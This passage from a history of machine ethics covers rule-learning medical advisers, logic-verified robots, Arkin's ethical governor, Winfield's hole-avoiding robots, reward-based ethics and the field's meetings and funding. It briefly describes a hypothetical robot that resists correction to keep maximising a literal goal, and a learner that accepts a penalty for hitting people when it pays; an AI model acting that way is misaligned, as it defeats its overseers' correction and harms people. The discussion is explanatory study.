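In the example, the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would do harm, so the worker should try again. If the same patient had refused after calm, well-informed thought, the autonomy scores might be −2 and +2. The difference would be −4, so the first condition would fail and the worker should accept the refusal.

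This type of dilemma has only 18 possible cases, and the rule gave the right answer in the 14 that the learner had not seen. It succeeded at generalising, but over a very small set of cases. The right answers came from one book's discussion of similar cases, and the team assumed that bioethicists in general agreed with it. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly as duties are added. Each difference can take nine values, from −4 to +4, so three duties allow 9³ = 729 combinations in principle, and the seven duties on Ross's own list allow 9⁷, or about 4.8 million. Fourteen correct answers are very weak evidence that ethicists would agree over that range, or that a short rule would capture their agreement if they did.

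MedEthEx, the advice program the team built around the rule, asks its user questions about the case and converts the answers into scores. The user therefore has to judge whether the patient's fear is irrational, and that judgment is much of the ethical difficulty.

### From adviser to robot

EthEl applies a rule of the same kind to reminding patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how many hours it would take for that harm to happen and for that good to be lost. Over time, the program raises the scores for reminding the patient. It reminds the patient when the rule favours doing so, and notifies the doctor if the patient ignores the reminder and the scores climb far enough. It would remind a patient about a missed heart drug sooner than about a missed vitamin pill.

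In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) described putting the rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could walk to a patient, hand over the medicine, talk, and email the doctor. They believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. They also imagined a typical day in a care home for a fuller version of EthEl, which would fetch drinks and call a nurse for a resident in distress. That version would need a more complicated principle.

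Anderson and Anderson's version of the rule for a care robot omits the condition that the patient's decision be less than fully autonomous. Under this version, the robot should challenge a decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. The omission hardly matters for a reminder, which is a minor intrusion even on somebody who has thought the matter through. But in the original dilemma, the shorter rule would have health workers challenge every well-considered refusal of a life-saving treatment. A principle that works in one narrow task can therefore be wrong in another, even when both involve the same three duties.

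The Andersons thought EthEl only just met Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent, within its limited domain. That is generous, because a doctor has to identify the ethically relevant facts and give them to EthEl as numbers. But unlike an ordinary alarm clock, EthEl does consult a principle and could cite it as a justification.

In 2014, GenEth turned the method into a general tool. Ethicists enter cases, and the system learns explicit rules for choosing between actions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, lists GenEth among the few that had both been tested against expert judgement and had their code published.

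### Proving that a robot obeys

A learned rule may be wrong in some case nobody has tried. Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello wanted a guarantee, and in 2006 they proposed to get it from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Write O(a) for "a is obligatory". An action is permitted when refraining from it is not obligatory:

P(a) = not O(not a).

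A hospital's code might say that nobody may force a dose on a competent patient who refuses it. A programmer would write this as a rule whose conclusion is O(not force), meaning that not forcing the dose is obligatory. If the robot's database records that the patient is competent and has refused, a theorem prover can derive that conclusion. P(force), the statement that forcing the dose is permitted, is then false, so the robot must not do it. Bringsjord and his colleagues wanted to prove that the robot takes only permitted actions and that it performs every obligatory one. No robot can perform every obligatory action if its code contains both O(a) and O(not a), so they made an exception for conflicts.

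Users choose the ethical code, and the method uses logic to check that the robot follows it. Ordinary deontic logic has to be adapted for this because it deals with what ought to be the case, rather than what each agent ought to do. That a patient ought to get her medicine, for example, does not settle whether the robot, the nurse or her son ought to bring it. The team showed that the approach was feasible by using Athena, a computer proof system, to encode a logic about what agents ought to do.

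A proof is much stronger evidence than a handful of successful examples, but it establishes something narrower. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that proving a system correct assumes there is already a correct and widely accepted specification. The proof also relies on the facts in the database. If a patient is delirious but the database lists him as competent, the robot will do the wrong thing even though every step of the proof is valid. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* raises related objections to such systems. The frame problem is, roughly, how a reasoner can work out which of countless facts matter to a decision, and a theory of mind is an understanding of what other people believe and want. A proof system has neither a solution to the frame problem nor a theory of mind unless someone supplies it.

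The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a more limited safeguard for armed robots. In his 2007 design, the robot's ordinary software proposes an action. A separate component, the "ethical governor", checks the action against the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and blocks it if they forbid it. The rules take priority, and calculations about consequences operate within the limits they set.

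An engineer who uses an existing body of law doesn't have to choose a moral theory, and Tolmeijer and colleagues credit Arkin with the point that a restricted domain makes a system easier to build and test. They report, though, that the 2007 design was evaluated only with example scenarios. These can show that the governor blocks a forbidden attack when the scenario describes it correctly. Checking proposals against rules cannot settle the harder question of whether a robot on a battlefield could tell a fighter from a civilian or notice that somebody was trying to surrender.

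### Robots that predict a fall

Alan Winfield wrote in an introductory book on robotics that robots cannot be ethical. Two years later he had completely changed his mind, as he explained in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013). He now thought a robot could be at least minimally ethical if it carried a simulation of itself and its surroundings and tested actions in that simulation before taking them.

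Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built one. Its "consequence engine" simulates each possible action and gives the result a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, both for the robot and for any person nearby. In their introductory example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
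| **Ahead left** | 0 | 10 |
| **Straight ahead** | 10 | 10 |
| **Ahead right** | 4 | 4 |
| **Stand still** | 0 | 10 |

A robot that protected only itself would turn left or stop. Under the ethical rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous for the person. Here, it goes right and bumps into her at low speed, which keeps her out of the hole.

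This rule is close to Asimov's first and third laws, and following it literally can cause some of the same problems. It would send the robot into the hole, at a danger of 10, to reduce a person's danger from 4 to 3.

Winfield and colleagues used small wheeled robots called e-pucks, both as the ethical robot and as stand-ins for people. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, that only the ethical robot could detect. Twice a second, an external laptop simulated about 30 possible actions, each for 10 seconds into the future.

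With one "person" in danger, the robot left its route, headed the other e-puck off and then continued to its goal. It succeeded in every run. With two in danger at about the same time, it did much worse. Winfield (2014) gave the raw counts in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*:

| Rescued | Runs (of 33) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 14 | 42% |
| **One** | 16 | 48% |
| **Both** | 3 | 9% |

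The robot had enough time to save one of the two e-pucks in every run. It sometimes saved neither because it set off towards one, detected the danger to the other and changed course. The program reconsidered its decision every half-second and had no rule for sticking to it. In more than half of the runs, small accidental differences in timing broke the tie. The robot saved 22 of the 66 e-pucks, when choosing one at random and keeping to the choice should have saved at least 33. A reader commenting on Winfield's post quoted an Asimov novel in which robots have the same problem.

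Winfield had deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly because he thought ethicists rather than engineers should write it. Because he left it out, the result usefully shows how a system that works perfectly with one person can fail badly when a second arrives, even with the same principle and hardware.

The robot relied on a tracking system to locate everything and on a map already loaded into its simulator, and it could not respond to changes in the environment. It could simulate thirty single actions in half a second, but planning just two moves ahead would mean simulating 30 × 30 = 900 futures, the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill complained about.

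Winfield notes that a robot with consequentialist ethics is easier to build than one with an ethics of duty or virtue, because a simulator can estimate consequences. This explains why consequentialism was chosen but does not justify the choice. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) developed the approach further as an alternative to checking logical statements. A simulation can predict that a robot's path ends in a hole without a rule about holes, but a person still has to decide that falling into one is bad.

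### Ethics as a reward

Some researchers wanted machines to learn ethics from examples well before this became common. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed mining the web for what people consider acceptable, an idea they called "democracy-dependent algorithms". In 2006 Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible answers to cases it had not seen. Guarini still concluded that a moral reasoner needs principles, because it must be able to question the cases it learned from.

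Most of the later learning systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards or penalties, and gradually learns a policy (a way of choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. Papers applying it to machine ethics have become more frequent since 2020. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed them in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* and found that the most common way to incorporate ethics was to change the reward.

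Their examples include a "public civility game". Rubbish blocks an agent's path to its goal. The agent can throw it out of the way, at other agents, or make a detour to put it in a bin. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the goal is worth 10 points and each move costs 1. Throwing the rubbish gets the agent there in 5 moves, for a score of 5, and using the bin takes 8 moves, for a score of 2. An ordinary learner will throw. The designer can add an ethical term,

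reward = task reward + w × ethical reward,

where the ethical reward is −1 for hitting somebody and w is its weight. Throwing now scores 5 − w, so the agent learns to use the bin if w is greater than 3. But if a throw hits somebody only half the time, the average penalty is w/2 and the weight has to exceed 6. If the bin is further away, it has to be higher still. The designer has in effect set a price for hitting people, and the agent will pay it whenever the detour costs more.

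*Multi-objective* learning treats the task and the ethics as separate goals, so a designer can see the trade-off between them and decide how to make it. *Constrained* learning maximises the task reward subject to a limit. If the limit is zero expected hits, throwing is never worthwhile, however long the detour. Some versions also require good behaviour during training, which matters outside games because a learner that works by trial and error may have to hit several people before it learns not to.

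A designer who cannot write down the right reward can use demonstrations instead. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an expert performs the task, and the program infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then learns to earn that reward. One test setting is vegan Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical even though the ordinary game gives points for it. The method's weakness is that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A player who never eats a ghost may be following a principle or just keeping away from ghosts. These two motives could lead to different behaviour in situations that the demonstrations did not include.

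Vishwanath and colleagues found that most of these papers did not aim to follow a particular moral theory, and that most did not say whose ethics the agent was learning. The reviewers often had trouble seeing what the examples had to do with ethics. One agent learned people's preferences about where to place colours in Tetris, and a robot chef learned to cook what its owner liked. The same technique would teach an agent to be kind or to cook well, so success at learning a preference is weak evidence about ethics in particular.

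### The lack of shared tests

The civility agent, EthEl and Truth-Teller have never been tested on the same problem, so nobody can say whether one is more ethical than another. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks, no standard tasks and no agreement on what the correct output would be. More than half of the systems they surveyed had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked scenarios. Published code was rare, so other teams could seldom repeat the work.

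Evaluation remains a problem in reinforcement learning research. Vishwanath and colleagues report that teams shared very few test settings. Four papers used the civility game, but all came from one team. Researchers generally compared their agent with one that had no ethics at all. This is a weak test, because an agent that loses points for hitting people will nearly always hit fewer of them than an agent without that penalty. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a more recent survey, classifies systems by how they are evaluated, as well as by the source of their ethics and how they reach decisions.

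Machine ethics teams had no common tests, and their work looks more like a series of fresh starts than one continuous research programme. Individual teams did build on their own earlier work, as the Andersons did from MedEthEx to GenEth. But Tolmeijer and colleagues describe separate clusters of researchers who confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with other clusters.

A common test would need an agreed standard, and each candidate has a flaw. Majorities have approved of slavery, ethicists disagree, and the law in most places permits lying to a friend. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend starting with sets of everyday cases from a single domain, such as medicine, on which experts in that domain agree. Such a benchmark could still miss the hardest part of the job, which is noticing an ethical problem in the first place. Only 27% of the systems they surveyed processed their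 input automatically. The rest needed a person to translate the situation into scores or symbols first, and a benchmark made of cases already translated this way would not test whether a machine could recognize an ethical problem itself.

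## Who organised and paid for the work: meetings, journals and grants

The clusters that Tolmeijer and colleagues found among the builders of ethical machines came out of different communities. Philosophers of computing, AI researchers, roboticists, military agencies and writers on superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond that of humans) mostly held their own meetings and raised their own money. Conference programmes, journal issues and grant awards record names and dates, so they are more reliable than memory for establishing who did what and when, but they are much weaker evidence of who influenced whom.

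### Philosophers of computing

Philosophers organised the field of computer ethics long before anyone organised machine ethics. *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) begins the older field's institutional history with professional codes. The Association for Computing Machinery adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966 and had a special interest group on computers and society from 1969. In 1985 Moor published *What is Computer Ethics?* in the journal *Metaphilosophy*, and Deborah Johnson published the first textbook. Terrell Ward Bynum and Simon Rogerson started the ETHICOMP conferences in Leicester in 1995. A second conference series, CEPE (Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry), began in 1997, and the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* began in 1999.

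Computer ethics grew throughout the second AI winter. Müller gives two reasons, neither of which depended on how well AI was doing: computers were moving out of laboratories into offices and homes, and universities were adding ethics to computer science degrees, which created teaching jobs and demand for textbooks.

Most work in computer ethics was about people, but the field gave machine ethics places to publish. *Ethics and Information Technology* published a 2005 paper by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach on top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. *Minds and Machines* began to accept ethics papers while Moor was its editor, from 2001 to 2010. In 2004 it published Floridi and Sanders's argument that something without a mind can be a moral agent, and in 2007 the Andersons' report on their first symposium. Moor had written about computer ethics for two decades before he classified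 ethical machines in 2006, so for him, at least, machine ethics extended an older field.

The field had little prestige among other philosophers. As far as Müller could tell in 2022, *Mind*, *Ethics* and three other leading philosophy journals had never published a paper on digital ethics, although *Science* and *Nature* had published some. Until a few years earlier, nearly all the specialists had worked at institutions on the margins of mainstream philosophy. This probably made engineers' conferences more attractive to them.

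### The 2004 paper and the 2005 symposium

In April 2000 Britain's AI society, the AISB, held a symposium in Birmingham on AI, ethics and "(quasi-)human rights". There the computer scientist Joanna Bryson proposed, partly as a joke, a league of robot-builders who would refuse to exploit people's sympathy for machines. One slogan was "AI: Art not Soul". Bryson thought that responsibility should stay with people, so this early symposium included at least one argument against machine ethics.

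The field got its name four years later, when Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented *Towards Machine Ethics* in San Jose. They gave the paper at a workshop on how software agents organise themselves, part of the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They wrote that earlier research had asked how people should use machines, and occasionally how people should treat them, but had left all the ethical reasoning to people.

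In November 2004 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, awarded the team $110,631 for the next two years. The grant, recorded in NSF's *SGER* (2005), came through Small Grants for Exploratory Research, a scheme that let NSF staff approve projects without outside review. The team promised two prototypes, a position paper, a website and an AAAI symposium. One prototype would learn how much weight to give competing duties, and this became the work on patients who refuse treatment.

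The notice also describes the ethics of machines as a concern since the beginning of the 20th century that "has seen little serious scientific effort". So the applicants, like Gips in 1991, did not think they were reviving anything. Their description is not conclusive, since grant applicants have a reason to call their subject neglected.

The symposium took place on 4–6 November 2005 at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia. AAAI lists it as one of eight symposia that weekend, including one on AI in the care of the elderly. A seminar on AI funding preceded the symposia. The published report, AAAI (2005), contains 19 papers, including the first version of Moor's classification, a paper by Bringsjord's team on deontic logic, and one by McLaren on his two programs for comparing cases.

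Few of the papers described working systems. Wallach (2007), who took part, recalled only three presentations about implementations and called them "pretty primitive". Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, had named four. By either count, roughly four-fifths of the papers were philosophy, law or proposals for programming a moral theory.

The organisers also rejected a paper on superintelligent machines by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, although they offered him a poster. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that every paper on implementation relied on logic, apart from one by Guarini on neural networks, and that nobody had considered reinforcement learning. Hibbard was hardly impartial, since his own paper had been rejected, but his second complaint looks stronger in hindsight because many later systems use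 reinforcement learning.

NSF awarded a second grant, of $76,243, for a "general ethical dilemma analyzer", the project that produced GenEth, between 2011 and 2015 (NSF, *EAGER*, 2011). According to the project summary, breakthroughs in ethical theory were likely to follow. EAGER succeeded the earlier exploratory scheme, and the same programme officer, Ephraim Glinert, handled both awards. The two grants totalled $186,874 over a decade, so the Andersons' part of the field depended on very little public money, and perhaps on one official's willingness to take a risk on it.

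### From symposium to books

The symposium's papers quickly became a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine for AI practitioners published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The Andersons edited the issue, dated July/August 2006, and all eight of its main articles came from people or teams who had contributed to the symposium. Moor added the word "Difficulty" to the title of his 2005 talk, *The Nature and Importance of Machine Ethics*, for the magazine. Because of this overlap, the symposium and the special issue should count as a single piece of evidence that a community existed.

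These contributors most often said they were motivated by machines starting to act without supervision. Allen and colleagues opened with driverless trains, which already ran at airports and in the Paris and Copenhagen metros. They asked whether an out-of-control train should take into account that five railway workers were on one track and a child was on the other. They wanted engineers to go beyond noticing the values they build into a system by accident, because hundreds of people contribute to a complex machine and none can predict everything it will do. They also listed "machine morality", "artificial morality" and "computational ethics" as other names for the field.

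Wallach came to the field from outside philosophy and computer science departments. He had run computer consulting companies until 2001, then taught undergraduate seminars on robot ethics at Yale and chaired a study group on technology and ethics there. Oxford University Press published Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* in late 2008, dated 2009. Only about 100 of the book's about 450 cited sources dealt with the main questions of machine ethics. The publisher advertised it as the first book on the challenge of building artificial moral agents. But Danielson's *Artificial Morality* had appeared sixteen years earlier, and Wallach and Allen's 2006 article with Smit had dated the attempt to put ethics into programs from Danielson's work.

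Cambridge University Press published the Andersons' collection, also called *Machine Ethics*, in 2011. Its introduction calls the subject "a new field of research". The book brought together the symposium's speakers and Gips, Clarke, Danielson and Hall, whose early work had developed largely in isolation. One section covers problems with the project, and its contributors include Drew McDermott, who had warned of an AI winter in 1984.

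Anderson and Anderson argued in the introduction that machine ethics was already overdue, and gave the example of a reminder robot then in production. In a demonstration video, the robot makes a woman show it her empty pillbox and lectures her about her medicine while a relative watches over the internet. Anderson and Anderson wanted AI researchers to defer to ethicists about when a machine's behaviour raises an ethical problem, and ethicists to be precise enough for their ideas to be programmed. They had asked for the same mutual respect in *AI Magazine* in 2007, where they called the field "inherently interdisciplinary". The contributors disagreed about the goal, and McLaren and two others were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

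### Roboticists and the ethics of their own profession

Nearly two years before the Arlington symposium, roboticists held a much grander meeting in Italy. Gianmarco Veruggio, an engineer who ran the Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics) in Genoa, organised the First International Symposium on Roboethics at Villa Nobel in Sanremo on 30–31 January 2004. He worked with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. The closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), describes a press conference at the Italian Senate, a telegram from the president of the republic and a gala dinner paid for by the Sanremo casino. All three national television news programmes sent crews. About a hundred experts attended, according to Festival della Scienza's *Anteprima di Ciao Robot* (2007), the programme for a documentary about the event.

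In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) argued that roboticists should discuss the ethical problems of their field before anything alarming happened. In nuclear physics and genetic engineering, this discussion had come only after alarming events, and the public in many countries had then demanded strict controls or a complete halt. His concern was partly for the public and partly for the profession.

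At the final round table in Sanremo, Kazuo Tanie, the president of IEEE's robotics society, proposed a committee on the subject. The society set up a permanent one that year, with Tanie, Paolo Dario of the Pisa laboratory and Ronald Arkin as members. The European Robotics Research Network (EURON), which the European Union funded, paid for a working meeting in Genoa in early 2006. The meeting produced a 42-page "roadmap" with contributions from more than 50 people.

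Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) explicitly addressed the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, "not the robot and its artificial ethics". It looked only about ten years ahead and treated robot consciousness and free will as premature topics. It did not dismiss machine ethics, but argued that putting an artificial ethics into robots' control systems would be sensible only after roboethics had taken root in society. The Sanremo meeting therefore belongs to the history of robot ethics, a neighbouring field to machine ethics. Counting every meeting with "robot" and "ethics" in its title would make machine ethics look larger and better funded than it was.

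The EU also funded two projects on the ethics of robots and related technologies, ETHICBOTS (2005–2008) and ETICA (2009–2011), which Capurro describes in *The Quest for Roboethics*. When the South Korean government was drafting an ethical charter for robots, Veruggio commented in *Model behaviour* that a charter should contain answers, but roboethics was still "identifying the real questions".

In September 2010 two British research councils invited about two dozen people to discuss how robots should fit into society. The group, which included Bryson and Winfield, wrote five principles under which robots are products and it should always be possible to find out who is responsible for one. Winfield was not yet convinced that robots could be ethical, but within four years he had built his hole-avoiding robots.

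### Military money

Arkin, who attended Sanremo and sat on the IEEE committee, connected the roboticists to another funder. The US Army Research Office supported his 2007 design for an "ethical governor" on armed robots. He argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than people do, citing an army survey in which fewer than half of the American soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

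George Bekey, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, accepted several large defence contracts in the 1990s while growing "increasingly uncomfortable" with military robots. In *Robots and Ethics*, an interview published by Austria's defence ministry, he recalled that a large part of American robotics funding came from the Defense Department. He joined the IEEE committee because of his concerns, then wrote a proposal on robot ethics with the philosopher Patrick Lin. The Office of Naval Research chose it over many competitors.

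The navy paid Bekey, who was uneasy about military robots, to study their risks. This is some evidence that funders were not buying approval, though they could still influence which questions researchers asked. Bekey was just as worried about hospital robots, but he was still waiting to hear whether NSF would fund a study of them when newspapers around the world had already covered the naval report.

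The largest sum came in 2014, when the Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million over five years for university research on giving robots moral competence. The recipients were at Tufts, Rensselaer, Brown, Yale and Georgetown, and included Bringsjord and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz. The award was about 40 times as much as NSF's two grants to the Andersons put together:

$7,500,000 / $186,874 ≈ 40.

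The comparison slightly overstates the navy's contribution, since its money was split among several laboratories and partly spent on studying how people make moral judgements. Even so, practical work depended heavily on one funder. In 2019 Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots. Two came from Bringsjord's and Scheutz's laboratories and a third from Arkin's, although Arkin's robot mediated between patients and carers and had no military purpose.

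Bryson objected that talk of ethical robots lets people pretend that a machine, and not the government that deployed it, is responsible for a killing. She did not object to military money in principle and had also taken it herself.

### Writers on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer in his early twenties, worried instead about machines that could rewrite their own programs. He thought laws like Asimov's were useless because such a machine could delete them, so it would have to want to keep its good goals. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) set out these ideas and came out through the Singularity Institute, a small organisation supported by private donors.

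Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should treat its stated goals as a fallible description of what its programmers meant. Suppose they tell a hospital robot to maximise the number of empty pillboxes. If the robot takes this as its final goal, it has a reason to resist correction, because it would empty fewer boxes once corrected. If it instead treats the instruction as evidence of an unstated aim, the patients' health, it has a reason to welcome correction, which gives it better information about that aim. The hard part is building a machine that treats its goals this way, and Yudkowsky had no working system.

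Machine ethicists mostly distanced themselves from such work. Hibbard's rejection is one sign of this, and the founders also described it as a policy. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson said the team had deliberately restricted itself to immediate, practical problems because so many people thought the whole subject was science fiction.

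The speculative side soon had its own conferences. Müller dates the ethics of AI as a field from a 2012 meeting on the impacts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The Arlington symposium had taken place seven years earlier. Historians who start from the superintelligence literature can therefore date the field later than those who start from the AI societies.

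In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books. One of its main topics was the "value-loading problem" of how to get human values into a machine before it becomes too powerful to correct. This problem is close to the central question of machine ethics, but with much higher stakes and far less attention to applications in hospitals.

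Large private donations followed. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. In July 2015 the institute divided about $7 million of it, nearly as much as the navy's five-year programme, among 37 research projects. Most were alignment projects, aimed at making AI safe and reliable, but some were clearly machine ethics. Vincent Conitzer at Duke received a grant to build ethics into AI, and Francesca Rossi received one to study ethical principles in collective decisions. Wallach's grant paid for three annual workshops that brought machine ethicists together with AI researchers and engineers.

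### A larger field around a small one

Governments and companies quickly took up AI ethics after 2016. Winfield and colleagues counted seven sets of ethical principles for AI in 2017 alone, and more than 20 countries announced national AI strategies within about two years. AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery, two of the largest computing societies, founded a joint conference on AI, ethics and society, known as AIES, which first met in New Orleans in February 2018. The conference gave machine ethics a regular venue, but only as one of many topics, including jobs, law and fairness.

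In 2019 *Proceedings of the IEEE*, one of the oldest journals in electrical engineering, devoted an issue to machine ethics. Winfield and colleagues, who edited the issue, described machine ethics as the smaller of two branches of robot and AI ethics. They called the other branch, which covers the conduct of developers and users, "by far the largest", and also included papers from it on education, regulation and governance.

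The editors of this prestigious special issue made two mistakes with the field's founding vocabulary in their introduction, which suggests how loosely the field held together. They credit Wallach and Allen's book with coining "artificial moral agent", a term that had appeared in the title of Allen, Varner and Zinser's paper nine years earlier. They also reverse the standard terms for method, calling it "top-down" to train a machine and "bottom-up" to constrain it with rules.

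### Rules that companies write for their own models

AI companies have since begun to produce written guidance on how their models should behave, including when a request is harmful or the model's duties conflict. This is machine ethics in the plain sense of the term, but it is harder to establish whether the people who wrote the guidance learned anything from machine ethics research.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues gave a short list of written principles to a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles. It then judged which of two answers followed them better, and these judgements were used as the reward for reinforcement learning. One principle was to prefer what a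 wise and ethical person would be more likely to say. Bai and colleagues admitted choosing the principles in a rather ad hoc way, and they cited mainly recent research on language models.

Anthropic published a fuller constitution in 2023 and named its sources, which included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules that DeepMind, a Google laboratory, had written for a chatbot. The much longer constitution of January 2026, whose lead author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, relies more on good judgement than on fixed rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions, and for now gives human oversight priority over the model's other values. It discusses ethics at length but does not cite the machine ethics literature. Another of its authors, Joe Carlsmith, had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that contributed about $1.2 million to the Future of Life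 Institute's 2015 grants. The visible connections are therefore with the writers on superintelligence, not with the Arlington symposium.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This ranking looks more like Asimov's laws than like the Andersons' competing duties, though the resemblance doesn't prove that Microsoft borrowed from either.

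Anthropic's mixture of written principles and learning is also what Allen, Smit and Wallach called a hybrid approach in 2005. Again, two groups with the same problem could easily have reached the same answer separately. Company rulebooks rarely have reference lists, so an influence could go unacknowledged, but the available documents give no sign that machine ethics was a direct source for any of these rules.

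### The communities compared

| Community | Home discipline | Main motive | Venue | Funder | Lasting product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Philosophers of computing** | Philosophy | Responsible use of computers | ETHICOMP, CEPE | Universities, through teaching posts | *Ethics and Information Technology* |
| **AI researchers** | Computer science, with philosophers | Acceptable decisions by unsupervised machines | AAAI symposium, 2005 | NSF: $186,874 in two grants | The name "machine ethics"; the 2011 Cambridge volume |
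| **Roboticists** | Engineering | Facing ethical problems before a scandal | Sanremo, 2004; IEEE workshops | EURON; Italian sponsors | The IEEE committee and the 2006 roadmap |
| **Military-funded researchers** | Robotics, logic, psychology | Robots that obey the laws of war and can justify their actions | Funded university projects | US Army; Office of Naval Research: $7.5 million | Arkin's governor; several of the few working robots |
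| **Writers on superintelligence** | Philosophy and independent writing | Preventing a machine nobody can control | Books, online essays, private workshops | Private donors: about $7 million in 2015 | Much of AI alignment |
| **AI companies** | Machine learning | Safe and acceptable products | Company publications | Investors and customers | Written rules that can shape models in wide use |

The amounts are not directly comparable, since they cover different periods and mixtures of work. They also exclude private salaries and unpaid time. Even so, the group that gave machine ethics its name had by far the smallest known grants of the three groups with a figure in the table.

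### What the records leave out

Several people belong in more than one row of the table. Arkin appears in two. Wallach spoke at the Arlington symposium in 2005 and at the Singularity Summit, a meeting of the superintelligence community, in 2007. He received funding from the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

The communities were divided, but informal ties made the division less complete than their later conferences suggest. Wallach mentions workshops that he co-chaired for three summers in Baden, Germany, before the AAAI symposium, and another that he and Allen held at Indiana University in 2006. The German workshops, which Smit also helped to organise, had little standing and seldom appear in histories of the field. Their 2003 proceedings, which Smit and Wallach helped to edit before they co-wrote *Why Machine Ethics?*, include Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.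 That paper contains one of the most famous thought experiments about superintelligence, in which a superintelligence turns the Earth into paperclips.

Wallach's recollections fill such gaps imperfectly. He placed the 2005 symposium in Alexandria, though it was held in neighbouring Arlington. He also described the German workshops as the only earlier ones to deal much with the subject, omitting the meetings in Birmingham and Sanremo.

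Work in languages other than English is easier to miss. The fullest account of Sanremo is in Italian. PhilArchive's entry for *Roboethics* lists a 2013 Korean paper on the theory and practice of roboethics, which a search of English titles would find only because its translated title is attached. Capurro discusses Japanese views of robots as a subject in their own right.

The German word *Maschinenethik* is an exact equivalent of "machine ethics", and searching for it turns up a good deal of work that English histories leave out. In 2013 Oliver Bendel, at a Swiss university of applied sciences, supervised the construction of GOODBOT, a chatbot designed to respond properly to users in distress. His later projects included a robot vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn published an introduction to the field, *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik*, in 2018, and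 Bendel's *Handbuch Maschinenethik* followed in 2019.

Earlier German work went under other names. In 2001 Thomas Christaller and colleagues published *Robotik*, a study of robots in society from a German academy for technology assessment, the attempt to foresee the effects of new technologies. Other scholars from the German-speaking countries wrote in English. In December 2006 the *International Review of Information Ethics*, which Capurro founded in Germany, devoted an issue to robots that included *Roboethics* by Veruggio and Operto (2006).

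All the books and systems here that use the German name appeared after the Cambridge volume of 2011, and the 2001 study was about how robots affect people. Including German-language work would make the field noticeably larger in the 2010s but would not make its starting date earlier.

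## Experiments on moral judgement, from self-driving cars to language models

Anderson and Anderson took the right answers for their medical program from one book, and Winfield's team chose the danger scores for its own robots. In 2015 researchers began to ask the public instead, at first a few hundred people at a time and soon millions. Psychologists helped lead the early surveys. Language researchers then used similar collections of judgements to train and test programs.

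### Whom should the car save?

The psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. They published the results in *Science* as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). The main question was what a self-driving car should do if it can avoid hitting pedestrians only by swerving and killing its passenger.

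In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in the second, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. People were also much less keen to own a car programmed to minimise deaths than to praise it. In the last survey, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, from 0 to 100. The median was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the law required to minimise deaths.

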